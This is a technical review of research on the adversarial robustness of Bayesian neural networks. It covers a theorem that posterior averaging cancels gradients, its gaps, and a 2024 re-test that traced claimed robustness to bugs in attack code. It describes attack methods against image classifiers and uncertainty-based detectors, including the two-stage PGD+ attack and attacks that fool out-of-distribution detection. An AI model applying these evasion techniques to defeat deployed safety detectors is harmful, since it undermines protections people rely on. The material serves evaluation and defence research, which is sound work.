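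A generative classifier could be robust, as the objection says, but improving the likelihood is not the way to find one. A designer who knew p(x|y) exactly could look for the adversarial Bayes classifier, the rule with the lowest error under attack, instead of applying Bayes' rule. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) finds that in simple examples its boundary is often close to that of the ordinary Bayes classifier, and that equally robust versions can differ in accuracy on unaltered inputs. A designer could also choose a model whose geometry suits the attack, even if it fits the data less well. ABS does this to some extent, since it assumes the same amount of pixel noise for all ten digits, much like the symmetric condition of Richardson and Weiss. This may partly explain its L2 robustness on MNIST, although Euclidean distance suits photographs less well.

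## 2020–2022: The argument that Bayesian posteriors are robust in the large-data limit

Averaging over a network's weights might provide robustness, even though an exact model of the images does not guarantee it. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) stated a theorem that, with unlimited data and unlimited network width, the posterior average of the loss gradient is zero, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in. The Bayesian detectors of 2017 and 2018 used disagreement between sampled networks to reject an input, whereas here the disagreements are supposed to cancel so that the average prediction stays correct.

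### From exact networks to a zero gradient

The proof has four steps:

1. **Every network is exact on the data.** Earlier theory shows that gradient descent on a wide enough network reaches the lowest possible loss if the data are unlimited. Every fully trained network then has zero loss on the whole data manifold, and all such networks agree there.
2. **Loss gradients point off the manifold.** The loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so moving along it changes nothing. Any gradient that remains must be perpendicular to the manifold. If the manifold filled every direction around an image, no gradient could remain at all.
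3. **Every network has a counterpart.** Suppose a network has the perpendicular gradient v at some image. Add a smooth function that is zero on the manifold, vanishes outside a small ball around the image, and has a slope there that turns v into −v. The new function gives the same answers on the data, and a network of unlimited width can represent it with some other setting of the weights.
4. **The two gradients cancel.** Both networks fit the data equally well. Under an uninformative prior, one so flat that it hardly favours any weights, Carbone and colleagues give them equal posterior weight, and v and −v average to zero.

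The theorem therefore says that

E[∇ₓ L(x, θ)] = 0

for almost every x on the data manifold, where the average is over weights θ drawn from the posterior.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and the sign of a network's score gives the class. One network has the score x₁ + 5x₂ and another has x₁ − 5x₂. Both scores equal x₁ on the data. At the point (1, 0), an attacker can fool the first network by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.2, and the second by raising it by the same amount. The average of the two scores is x₁, so changing x₂ does not affect it.

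Carbone and colleagues used this picture to explain why Bekasov and Murray's bootstrap ensemble had barely helped. Resampling the data makes the networks differ along the manifold but not in the directions perpendicular to it.

The gradients that averaging has to cancel can be large. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied ordinary two-layer networks trained on data in a linear subspace. Each first-layer weight vector has a part perpendicular to the subspace, which every training input multiplies by zero. Training never changes that part, so it keeps its random starting value. If ℓ of the d input directions lie off the subspace and k of the m hidden units are active, the perpendicular gradient has a length of at least

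√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and half the directions are off the subspace, this is about 0.35. Melamed and colleagues point out that a large gradient alone does not prove that an adversarial example exists. They prove that separately, for networks with far fewer hidden units than off-subspace directions, and a single small perturbation then works for many inputs.

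If the sampled networks have independent gradients of this kind, averaging 250 of them shortens the gradient by a factor of about 16 (√250) but does not remove it. Independently initialised ordinary networks would also differ in these directions, so the cancellation may not be specific to Bayesian inference. Carbone and colleagues conceded that the posterior is probably not the only ensemble with this property.

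### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs all of the following:

- **Unlimited data.** The loss must be zero on the whole manifold, not just on the training images. With stochastic gradient descent, every batch must consist of new examples.
- **Unlimited width and complete training.** The network must be able to represent the true function, and gradient descent must have converged. The theory also requires differentiable units, which excludes the ReLU units in many of the networks that Carbone and colleagues tested.
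- **Labels without noise.** Zero loss is possible only if every image has one certain label. Overlapping classes, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' example, do not qualify.
- **A smooth data manifold.** Smoothness may fail only on a negligible part of it. The clean image must lie exactly on the manifold.
- **An uninformative prior.** Carbone and colleagues allow a uniform prior or a wide Gaussian one.
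- **The exact posterior.** The average must run over all the networks in the true posterior, not over a finite sample or an approximation.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that no real network reaches this limit and that they had no rigorous way to measure how close a network comes to it. They had objected that nobody could check whether a network meets Gal and Smith's earlier conditions for having no adversarial examples, but their own conditions have the same drawback.

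### Two gaps in the 2020 proof

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), one reviewer objected that the proof seemed incomplete because it did not show that the perpendicular gradient averages to zero. The conference still accepted the paper.

Every function with slope v has a counterpart with slope −v, but the two slopes need not be equally probable. A flat prior gives every setting of the weights the same density, yet many settings can produce the same function. If the settings that produce a slope of +5 take up three times the volume of those that produce −5, the average over the two is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5.

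A Gaussian prior can add to the imbalance, because it favours small weights and the counterpart may need larger ones to produce its extra bump. Under a standard normal prior, increasing a network's squared weight norm by 10 lowers its density by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The counterpart may also differ between attacked images, as Carbone and colleagues note at the end of their proof, so step 3 does not give a single pairing of networks that works for every image.

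Exact cancellation does occur in one simple case. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the fit. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proved that the posterior for such a weight is the same as its prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero is symmetric, so each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever values the other weights take. The gradient with respect to a corner pixel, averaged over the posterior, is therefore zero on normal digits, at any width and with any amount of data.

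The other gap concerns the loss gradient, which the theorem shows to be zero. Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested a simpler derivation. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates around weights whose predictions match the truth. Any sensible loss is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is this slope times the gradient of the network's output, so it is zero too.

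The reviewer offered this as a more intuitive proof, but it also works for a single ordinary network. Suppose the score is x₁ + 100x₂, the correct score at (1, 0) is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The loss gradient there is 2 × (1 − 1) × (1, 100), which is zero. But lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 makes the score negative and changes the class. So we can't infer anything about robustness from a zero loss gradient at the clean image, with or without averaging. A zero gradient of the average score would be more informative.

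### The 2022 proof through Gaussian processes

In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers now described the averaging step as a conjecture and proved it in a narrower setting. They also stated a condition missing from the counterpart argument, that the weights that produce a given gradient must have the same total probability as the weights that produce the opposite one.

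Their proof avoids counterparts altogether. A very wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process, whose posterior mean is a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ:

mean(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the numbers αᵢ depend only on the training data. Suppose that K(x, xᵢ) = g(x·xᵢ), a function of the dot product, and that all the data lie in a linear subspace. Let v be a direction perpendicular to it. The slope of each kernel term along v is

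g′(x·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ)

Because v is perpendicular to every training input, v·xᵢ is zero and so is every term. The kernels of wide fully connected networks also depend on the squared length x·x, whose slope along v is 2v·x. This slope is also zero if x lies in the subspace.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the data | Any smooth manifold | Linear subspace |
| Amount of data | Unlimited | Any amount, for the perpendicular gradient |
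| Prior | Uninformative | Independent Gaussians |
| What averages to zero | Gradient of the loss | Perpendicular gradient of the network's output |
| Reason for the cancellation | Counterparts, with equal weight assumed | Gaussian-process formula |

With limited data, the gradient along the subspace need not be zero, because the network may still be wrong about some real images. Bortolussi and colleagues extended the result from regression to two-class classification, where the posterior is no longer Gaussian but its mean has the same form. They also stressed that the variance of the perpendicular gradient is generally not zero, so each sampled network can remain as vulnerable as before even though the perpendicular gradient averages to zero.

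The proof fails on a curved manifold. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the perpendicular direction at (1, 0) is (1, 0) itself. Its dot product with another data point, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6, so the corresponding term does not vanish. Bortolussi and colleagues still expected the cancellation to hold approximately, because under many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction.

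Real images lie near a linear subspace but not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of the 784 directions in MNIST account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 98 and 216 of 3,072 directions.

### Errors close to a point with zero gradient

Even where the theorem holds, it describes the slope at the clean image and not the values around it. Suppose the mean score is

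x₁ − 100x₂²

and the data again lie on x₂ = 0. At the point (1, 0), the slope in x₂ is −200x₂ = 0. The score is 1 there, falls to 0 at x₂ = 0.1, and is negative beyond that. The point therefore has an adversarial example just over 0.1 away, although its perpendicular gradient is exactly zero. Two networks with the scores x₁ + 5x₂ − 100x₂² and x₁ − 5x₂ − 100x₂² have this average, and they are counterparts in the sense of the 2020 proof.

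If a Gaussian process has a kernel that depends only on the dot product between inputs, its posterior mean stays constant at any distance perpendicular to the data subspace, because the dot products with the training inputs don't change. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between inputs, moving a distance t off the subspace multiplies every term of the mean by the same factor, so the mean shrinks but keeps its sign. The kernels of wide fully connected networks don't guarantee this, because they also depend on the squared length of the input, which grows by t², and the terms for different training inputs can change by different amounts. The score above can be written as x₁ + 100x₁² − 100(x₁² + x₂²), which depends only on x₁ and the squared length, so the Gaussian-process argument allows it. Experiments would have to show whether a real posterior curves so sharply.

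The corner pixels of MNIST show this kind of curvature in actual networks. Suppose a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, has an input of 1 on a clean digit, and its corner weights have a standard normal prior. The average slope of its output with respect to the corner pixels is zero at the clean digit, because positive and negative weights cancel. Brightening 100 corner pixels by 0.3 each, which is within the usual L∞ budget, changes the unit's input by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3. The unit's average output then rises from 1 to about 1.76, because the ReLU cuts off negative inputs but not positive ones.

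Izmailov and colleagues proved that the averaged prediction of a Bayesian network depends on the brightness of a pixel that was black in every training image. A single network trained with a penalty on large weights ignores that pixel, because the penalty drives its unused weights to zero. They then tested small networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on corrupted images. Some of these Bayesian networks did no better than guessing on MNIST digits with added brightness or fog, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a larger HMC network from the group's earlier work was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network, although it had been over five percentage points better on clean images. These corruptions are larger than adversarial perturbations and were not designed to cause errors, so the results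 show only that predictions can be unstable even when the gradient averages to zero over the posterior.

The theorem thus covers only attacks that start exactly at the clean image and follow the average gradient. This is a much weaker claim than robust accuracy, which concerns every perturbation in the budget. FGSM takes its only step from the clean image, and PGD without a random start would never leave it. But if PGD starts at x₂ = 0.01 in the quadratic example, the slope is −2, and each step that lowers the score raises x₂ further until the class changes. Carbone and colleagues' claim that the theorem makes any gradient-based attack ineffective therefore does not follow. An average score that is flat at the clean image but falls nearby is a case of gradient masking.

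### The gradient experiments

Carbone and colleagues first tested the limit on half-moons, a two-dimensional data set of points in two interleaved crescents. They trained BNNs by HMC with 32 to 512 hidden units and 5,000 to 15,000 training points, and kept the networks with more than 80% accuracy. The average loss gradient shrank as the networks and the training sets grew.

A 2022 experiment used a regression problem whose data lie exactly on the line x₁ = x₂, where the 2022 theorem applies. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC networks, depending on how much noise the model assumed in the data, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. With 16 units, it was between 0.056 and 0.113 for HMC networks and 0.434 for the ordinary network. Ordinary networks also became flatter with width, but more slowly. The Gaussian process had a perpendicular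 slope of zero on the line, as the theorem requires, but not away from it, where an attack with a random start would search.

Carbone and colleagues averaged the loss gradient over increasing numbers of posterior samples on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Single sampled networks had gradients far from zero, but the components of the average shrank as samples were added and settled near zero after about 100, sooner for HMC than for variational inference. Averaging shrinks any set of partly random gradients, so this result does not show how well a real posterior meets the theorem's conditions.

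The HMC network had about 1.8 million weights, and a NeurIPS reviewer doubted that samples from a network this large follow the posterior. The published settings give some reason for this doubt. Each proposal took 10 steps of size 0.002. With momenta of typical size 1, a weight moves by about 0.02 per sample, or about 0.45 over a random walk of 500 samples. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the samples cover only part of its spread in directions that the data don't constrain.

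### The reported robustness

Carbone and colleagues then attacked 500 images with FGSM and with 15 steps of PGD, both at an L∞ budget of 0.1, a third of the usual MNIST budget. They averaged gradients over 250 posterior samples. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracy they reported.

| Network | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
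| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took the success of the random changes as evidence that the gradients had vanished and made FGSM and PGD ineffective. But random changes within the budget are also an attack, so the robust accuracy of the first network is at most 85.0%, not 97.0%. Random changes did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four rows, and FGSM did more damage than PGD in three. Athalye and colleagues had listed both patterns as signs of gradient masking. Feng and colleagues re-tested the MNIST networks in 2024 and found that the reported figures did not hold up, but they did not dispute the theory for the infinite limit.

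A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the comparison had no ordinary network as a baseline. In 2022, Bortolussi and colleagues added one, and also reported clean accuracy and results for the Carlini-Wagner attack. They used 50 posterior samples and allowed perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
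| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

PGD now reduced accuracy more than FGSM in every row. On MNIST at the same budget, accuracy under PGD fell from 97.0% in 2020 to 86.4% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 50.8% for variational inference. The HMC network was seven percentage points less accurate on clean digits than the ordinary network, so it was well short of the exact fit that the theorem requires.

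Bortolussi and colleagues also tried the ZOO attack, which queries the model and estimates the gradient from differences in its output at nearby inputs. It was much less effective against the BNNs than against ordinary networks. But ZOO also relies on the gradient. In the quadratic example, the score is equal at x₂ = 0.01 and x₂ = −0.01, so the difference across the clean point is also zero. An attack that starts from a distant misclassified image, such as the Boundary Attack, would have been a more independent test.

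### Accuracy and robustness across a thousand networks

Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 BNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and compared them with ordinary networks. For each network, they measured how much FGSM changed the predicted probabilities on average. More accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. Among the BNNs trained with HMC, more accurate networks tended to be more robust, and wider networks were also more robust. BNNs trained by variational inference behaved more like the ordinary networks, tending to become less robust as accuracy rose.

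Carbone and colleagues read the HMC trend as a sign that accurate, wide networks approach the theorem's limit. However, a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the experiment varied the architecture less than its size implies. It tested 27 architectures, combining three widths, three activation functions and three depths, each with 36 sampler settings. Some of the trend may therefore reflect how well the sampler ran. The attack strength also differed between HMC, variational inference and ordinary training, so the effect sizes are not comparable across the three.

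The use of FGSM also limits the result, because this attack follows the gradient at the clean image, which the theorem predicts will vanish. A network closer to the limit should therefore resist FGSM better even if adversarial examples remain just as close to the clean image, so the correlation cannot distinguish robustness from gradient masking.

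## 2024: Re-testing the robustness claims for Bayesian neural networks

By 2021, several papers treated the robustness of BNNs as a known fact and built on it. Feng and colleagues re-examined every robustness claim they knew of that had public code and had not yet been refuted. These claims concerned Smith and Gal's dropout detector, the classifiers of Carbone and colleagues and of Bortolussi and colleagues, and a training penalty that Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*. The code for every claim contained errors that weakened the attacks, and the claimed robustness disappeared once the errors were corrected.

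In a 2021 Oxford thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, Blaas had already compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

### The loss of the mean and the mean of the losses

A BNN classifies an image by averaging the probabilities from its sampled networks. An attacker who wants to change the label should therefore raise the loss of that average:

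−log [ (1/K) Σₖ pₖ ]

where pₖ is the probability that network k gives the true class. Carbone and colleagues' code averaged the gradients of the separate losses instead, which amounts to raising a different quantity:

−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

Averaging over random draws, as EOT does, is right in both cases. The difference is what the attacker averages, and it shows in the gradients:

loss of the mean: −(Σₖ ∇pₖ) / (Σₖ pₖ)

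mean of the losses: −(1/K) Σₖ (∇pₖ / pₖ)

The first expression weights every network's ∇pₖ equally, while the second divides each by that network's own probability, so networks that are already wrong have the most influence.

Suppose two posterior samples give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. The mean is 0.475, which can still be the highest of ten classes because of the first network. An attack on the mean of the losses weights the gradients of the two probabilities in proportion to 1/0.9 and 1/0.05, or about 1.1 and 20, so the second network counts 18 times as heavily even though the attack has already fooled it.

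The attacker can then raise the mean of the losses, which is the wrong objective, without changing the prediction much. Lowering the second network's probability from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the mean of the losses by 1.15 but lowers the averaged probability only to 0.45. Lowering the first network's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the mean of the losses by only 0.29 but lowers the averaged probability to 0.275.

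The code of Zhang, Hua and colleagues computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network. On average this equals the gradient of the mean of the losses, so it has the same weakness, with extra noise. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on dropout also summed separate losses and worked well, but their loss stops falling once a network gives the wrong answer, so networks that are already fooled no longer affect the gradient.

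The same distinction affects how Carbone and colleagues' theorem relates to their experiments. They proved that the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses average to zero in a limit where every sampled network gives a clean image the same probability. In that limit, this average equals the gradient of the loss on the BNN's averaged prediction. Real sampled networks give different probabilities, so a zero average loss gradient implies little about the gradient of the BNN's prediction.

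### Other errors in the attack code

All the code applied softmax twice. Attack libraries written for ordinary networks take logits as input and apply softmax themselves, but a BNN has to apply softmax before averaging, so it already outputs probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the true class into e / (e + 9), or 0.23, and a probability of 0 into about 0.09. The loss can then vary only between about 1.5 and 2.5, instead of from zero to infinity.

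The second softmax makes the gradient much smaller wherever the attack is starting to succeed. When the true class has a probability of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is 0.99 with one softmax and about 0.01 with two. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so shrinkage alone would do limited harm to the attack. But the second softmax also changes the balance between classes and brings gradients closer to being rounded to zero.

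In Carbone and colleagues' networks, many gradients did reach zero, because the logits were so large that softmax exceeded the range of the computer's arithmetic. If two classes have logits of 300 and 100, the second has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and its gradient is zero too. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while they built the adversarial images. Logits of 3 and 1 give the second class a probability of 12%, which leaves a usable gradient. They then tested the images on the original network, so any mistakes it made were real.

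Smith and Gal's detector had further problems. They had used a dropout version of ResNet-50 to classify photographs of cats and dogs, and the detector had to separate adversarial images from clean ones and from images with random noise. Two errors affected this comparison:

- **Batch statistics.** Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations. In training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and at test time it should use fixed values. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed clean, adversarial and noisy images separately. The network's output could therefore depend on which kind of image filled the batch.
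- **Clipped noise.** The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels were on a scale of 0 to 255. This removed most of the content and made the noisy images look alike, so the network was unusually certain about them. The detector accepted them easily, which improved its measured performance without any better detection of adversarial images.

Zhang, Hua and colleagues' implementation of PGD used a step size of at least 10,000 on images whose pixels range from 0 to 1. After each step, the code clipped every pixel back into the perturbation budget, so the attack could only jump between the corners of the allowed region. Feng and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth of the budget.

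### What the corrected attacks found

The table compares the figures that Carbone and colleagues had reported for MNIST with the re-test.

| Network | Clean accuracy, re-test | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-test | PGD, reported | PGD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

HMC's reported 97.0% accuracy under the original PGD attack was no lower than the network's accuracy on clean digits, so the attack had apparently changed almost none of the network's predictions.

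The two sets of figures probably come from different perturbation budgets. Carbone and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues' appendix describes the re-test as using 0.3. Part of the fall from 97.0% to 2.2% may therefore come from the larger budget. Bortolussi and colleagues had themselves reported much lower figures at 0.1 in 2022, especially for variational inference.

Two results on Fashion-MNIST use the same perturbation budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues found a double softmax and averaged gradients in code that some of the same researchers had written for training robust BNNs. With these errors, an HMC network appeared to keep 40% accuracy, but after correction it would keep about 6%. Feng and colleagues also trained a new HMC network, which kept 6.7% accuracy under PGD, whereas Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% for theirs. The second comparison is between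 different architectures, but the first shows that code errors alone can make a network look much more robust than it is.

The dropout detector failed too. With the errors fixed, rejecting the most uncertain images did not raise accuracy on the rest, and epistemic uncertainty was no better than total uncertainty. The dropout network's gradients still shrank under a 40-step attack, so Feng and colleagues first attacked the same network with dropout switched off. They then started a second attack from the resulting images, which lowered the dropout network's uncertainty. With an L∞ budget of 10/255, this cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

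The results for Zhang, Hua and colleagues' penalty were unimpressive even in the original evaluation. At a budget of 0.16 on MNIST, where they had claimed the largest benefit, accuracy under 15-step PGD was 11.4% in the original set-up and 4.2% in the corrected one. At 0.3, it was 3.6% and 0.04%.

### New tests of four inference methods

Better BNNs could still be robust even if a claim about old code failed, so Feng and colleagues trained their own using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference and function-space variational inference (FSVI). FSVI is a newer method that fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights, and it had given some of the best uncertainty estimates for image classifiers.

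Each PGD attack took 40 steps and averaged the predictions of ten posterior samples at every step. The final predictions averaged 100 samples. In the table, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks are four-layer CNNs, and the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s, for which HMC was too slow.

| Method | MNIST: clean | MNIST: PGD, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: PGD, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD, ε = 8/255 |
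|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% | 94.8% | 5.3% |
| FSVI | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% | 93.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% |

Every network was less accurate under PGD than random guessing, which gives 10%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate under PGD than any of the Bayesian ones. Results varied much more between methods under FGSM. On MNIST, FSVI kept 41.9% accuracy, the ordinary CNN 37.2% and variational inference 2.6%, so a paper that used only FGSM could have ranked the methods in almost any order.

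Because PGD succeeded, the usual concern that an attack was too weak does not apply. Feng and colleagues did not need AutoAttack, the standard benchmark set of attacks, and they thought further tuning would bring the remaining few per cent close to zero.

The results are less clear at smaller perturbation budgets, where robust accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and on settings such as the width of the prior and the learning rate. Feng and colleagues plotted the range of robust accuracy for each kind of network and saw no marked advantage for BNNs. A modest advantage is still possible, and Bortolussi and colleagues had reported a large gap between HMC and ordinary networks at a budget of 0.1 on MNIST.

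The HMC result also depends on how well the sampler worked. Feng and colleagues describe discarding 100 samples and keeping the next 100, each produced by 20 steps of size 0.001. By the rough estimate applied to Carbone and colleagues' sampler, a weight moves about 0.02 per sample and about 0.3 over the whole run, so the samples would cover only part of a posterior that is wide in the directions the data do not constrain. Feng and colleagues report in the appendix that this configuration reached about 96% clean accuracy on MNIST, but their results table lists 99.3%, so the settings may have changed between runs. The network also had only about 100,000 weights, and they left open whether larger BNNs sampled with HMC would behave differently. Their results show that the BNNs people can train today are vulnerable, which is what the earlier claims were about, but do not settle how an exact posterior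 would behave.

### Attacking the detector with PGD+

A network's uncertainty might still expose adversarial images that it misclassifies. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected those with the highest total entropy, and measured accuracy on the rest (selective accuracy). They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results.

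If the classifier gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong, accuracy starts at 50%. Rejecting images at random keeps it there, so the average is 50%. A perfect detector rejects the adversarial images first, so its selective accuracy at rejection rate r is 0.5 / (1 − r) until it reaches 100% at r = 0.5. The worst detector rejects the clean images first, so its accuracy is zero from r = 0.5 on.

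Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst averages, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly. The exact curve gives 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2, or about 84.7%, for the best and 15.3% for the worst. The lowest scores in their semantic-shift experiments, 15.2% to 15.5%, are therefore about the lowest a detector can score.

Their strongest attack on the detector, PGD+, has two stages:

1. For 40 steps, raise the loss of the averaged prediction, using the label that the BNN itself gave the clean image. The attacker does not need the true label.
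2. From that point, take 40 more steps that lower the total entropy, and keep the image within ε of the original.

The order matters because entropy is low whether the network is sure of the right class or a wrong one. In a two-class problem, entropy is highest when the true class has a probability of 0.5. If that probability is 0.7, lowering the entropy pushes it towards 1, which makes the network more confident in the right answer. If the first stage has already reduced it to 0.3, lowering the entropy pushes it towards 0. PGD+ was stronger than both an 80-step attack on accuracy alone and an attack on a weighted sum of loss and entropy.

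| Average selective accuracy | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: PGD | MNIST: PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST: PGD+ | CIFAR-10: PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

PGD brought every method's detection score below 50%, except for HMC on MNIST, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. Raising the loss for 40 steps makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong, so predictions are more uncertain for clean images than for adversarial ones. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same effect when an iterative attack continued past the first mistake. FGSM stops too early to cause it, which explains why detectors tested only with FGSM looked good.

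The HMC detector on MNIST is an exception. It scored 60.2%, above the 50% expected by chance, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which images the attack had altered. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which fits the other results in the table better than this one. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC fell to 41.3%, worse than random rejection but still better than the other three methods. HMC's better approximation to the posterior gave more useful uncertainty under attack but no more accuracy. It is unknown whether a stronger attack would remove the MNIST exception, since PGD+ used only ten posterior samples per step and nobody has published an attack tuned to that detector.

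### Attacking semantic-shift detection

BNNs are used more often to recognise inputs from outside the training data than to detect attacks. For example, a classifier trained on digits should be unsure about a picture of a shoe. Researchers call this task semantic-shift detection, and Feng and colleagues were the first to attack it in BNNs.

They mixed equal numbers of normal test images and images from another data set: clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the Fashion-MNIST networks, and SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. The foreign images have no correct label, so they all count as errors. The attacker altered only the foreign images, using PGD steps to lower the network's uncertainty.

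Without the attack, the BNNs detected foreign images well. Their average selective accuracy was 84% on MNIST and 75% to 81% on the other two data sets, close to the maximum. After the attack, the three approximate methods scored between 15.2% and 21.4%. HMC scored 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on Fashion-MNIST, just below chance. The networks became more certain about altered house numbers than about real CIFAR-10 photographs, so a system that rejected uncertain inputs would have discarded the valid images first.

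FGSM was much weaker here as well, especially on CIFAR-10, where the detectors still scored 73% to 78%.

### The theorem and the criticised researchers' position

Feng and colleagues accept Carbone and colleagues' theorem as correct for the infinite limit and object only to the experiments offered in its support. The re-test's results are compatible with the theorem because none of the tested networks reaches that limit.

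The criticised researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The journal version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper went online on 22 April 2024, days before *Attacking Bayes* appeared. It repeats the claim that BNNs resist both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks in experiments, but also says that its theory covers only gradient-based attacks and that it is unclear whether BNNs resist other kinds.

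### Advice on evaluating Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the errors:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits a random model. For convex losses, this means attacking the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Check that the attack does not apply a second softmax.
3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
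4. Watch the gradients throughout the attack. In an attack on accuracy, they should never vanish.
5. Increase the budget to see whether the model breaks, and if it does, look for gradient masking. If it doesn't, attack an ordinary network that uses one posterior sample as its weights, or several fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack or a similar benchmark.
7. Design the attack for the whole system. If the system uses uncertainty to reject inputs, attack the uncertainty too.

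The fifth item would have exposed the problem in Carbone and colleagues' work most directly. Their individual sampled networks had large gradients, so an attacker could have fixed a few samples, built adversarial images against them, and tested those images on the full average. The last item applies to BNNs what Athalye and colleagues demanded of all defences in 2018.

Detection claims need this scrutiny as much as claims about accuracy. Feng and colleagues cite Tramèr's 2022 paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*, which shows how to turn a reliable detector into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes too much computation to be practical. A detector that worked at the standard perturbation budgets would therefore also be a breakthrough in robust classification.

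### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ changes a label and then lowers the entropy. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, call it a heuristic and derive attacks for any quantity that a Bayesian model predicts, in regression as well as classification. The first kind moves an average, such as the predicted mean, towards a value G* that the attacker chooses:

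minimise ‖μ(x′) − G*‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where μ(x′) is the model's average prediction for the altered input. The gradient is 2(μ(x′) − G*) times the gradient of μ, a product of two averages. Estimating both from the same random samples would give a biased result, so the attack draws separate samples for each.

The second kind targets the entire predictive distribution. The attacker picks a distribution π_A and minimises its KL divergence from the model's prediction, which has the gradient

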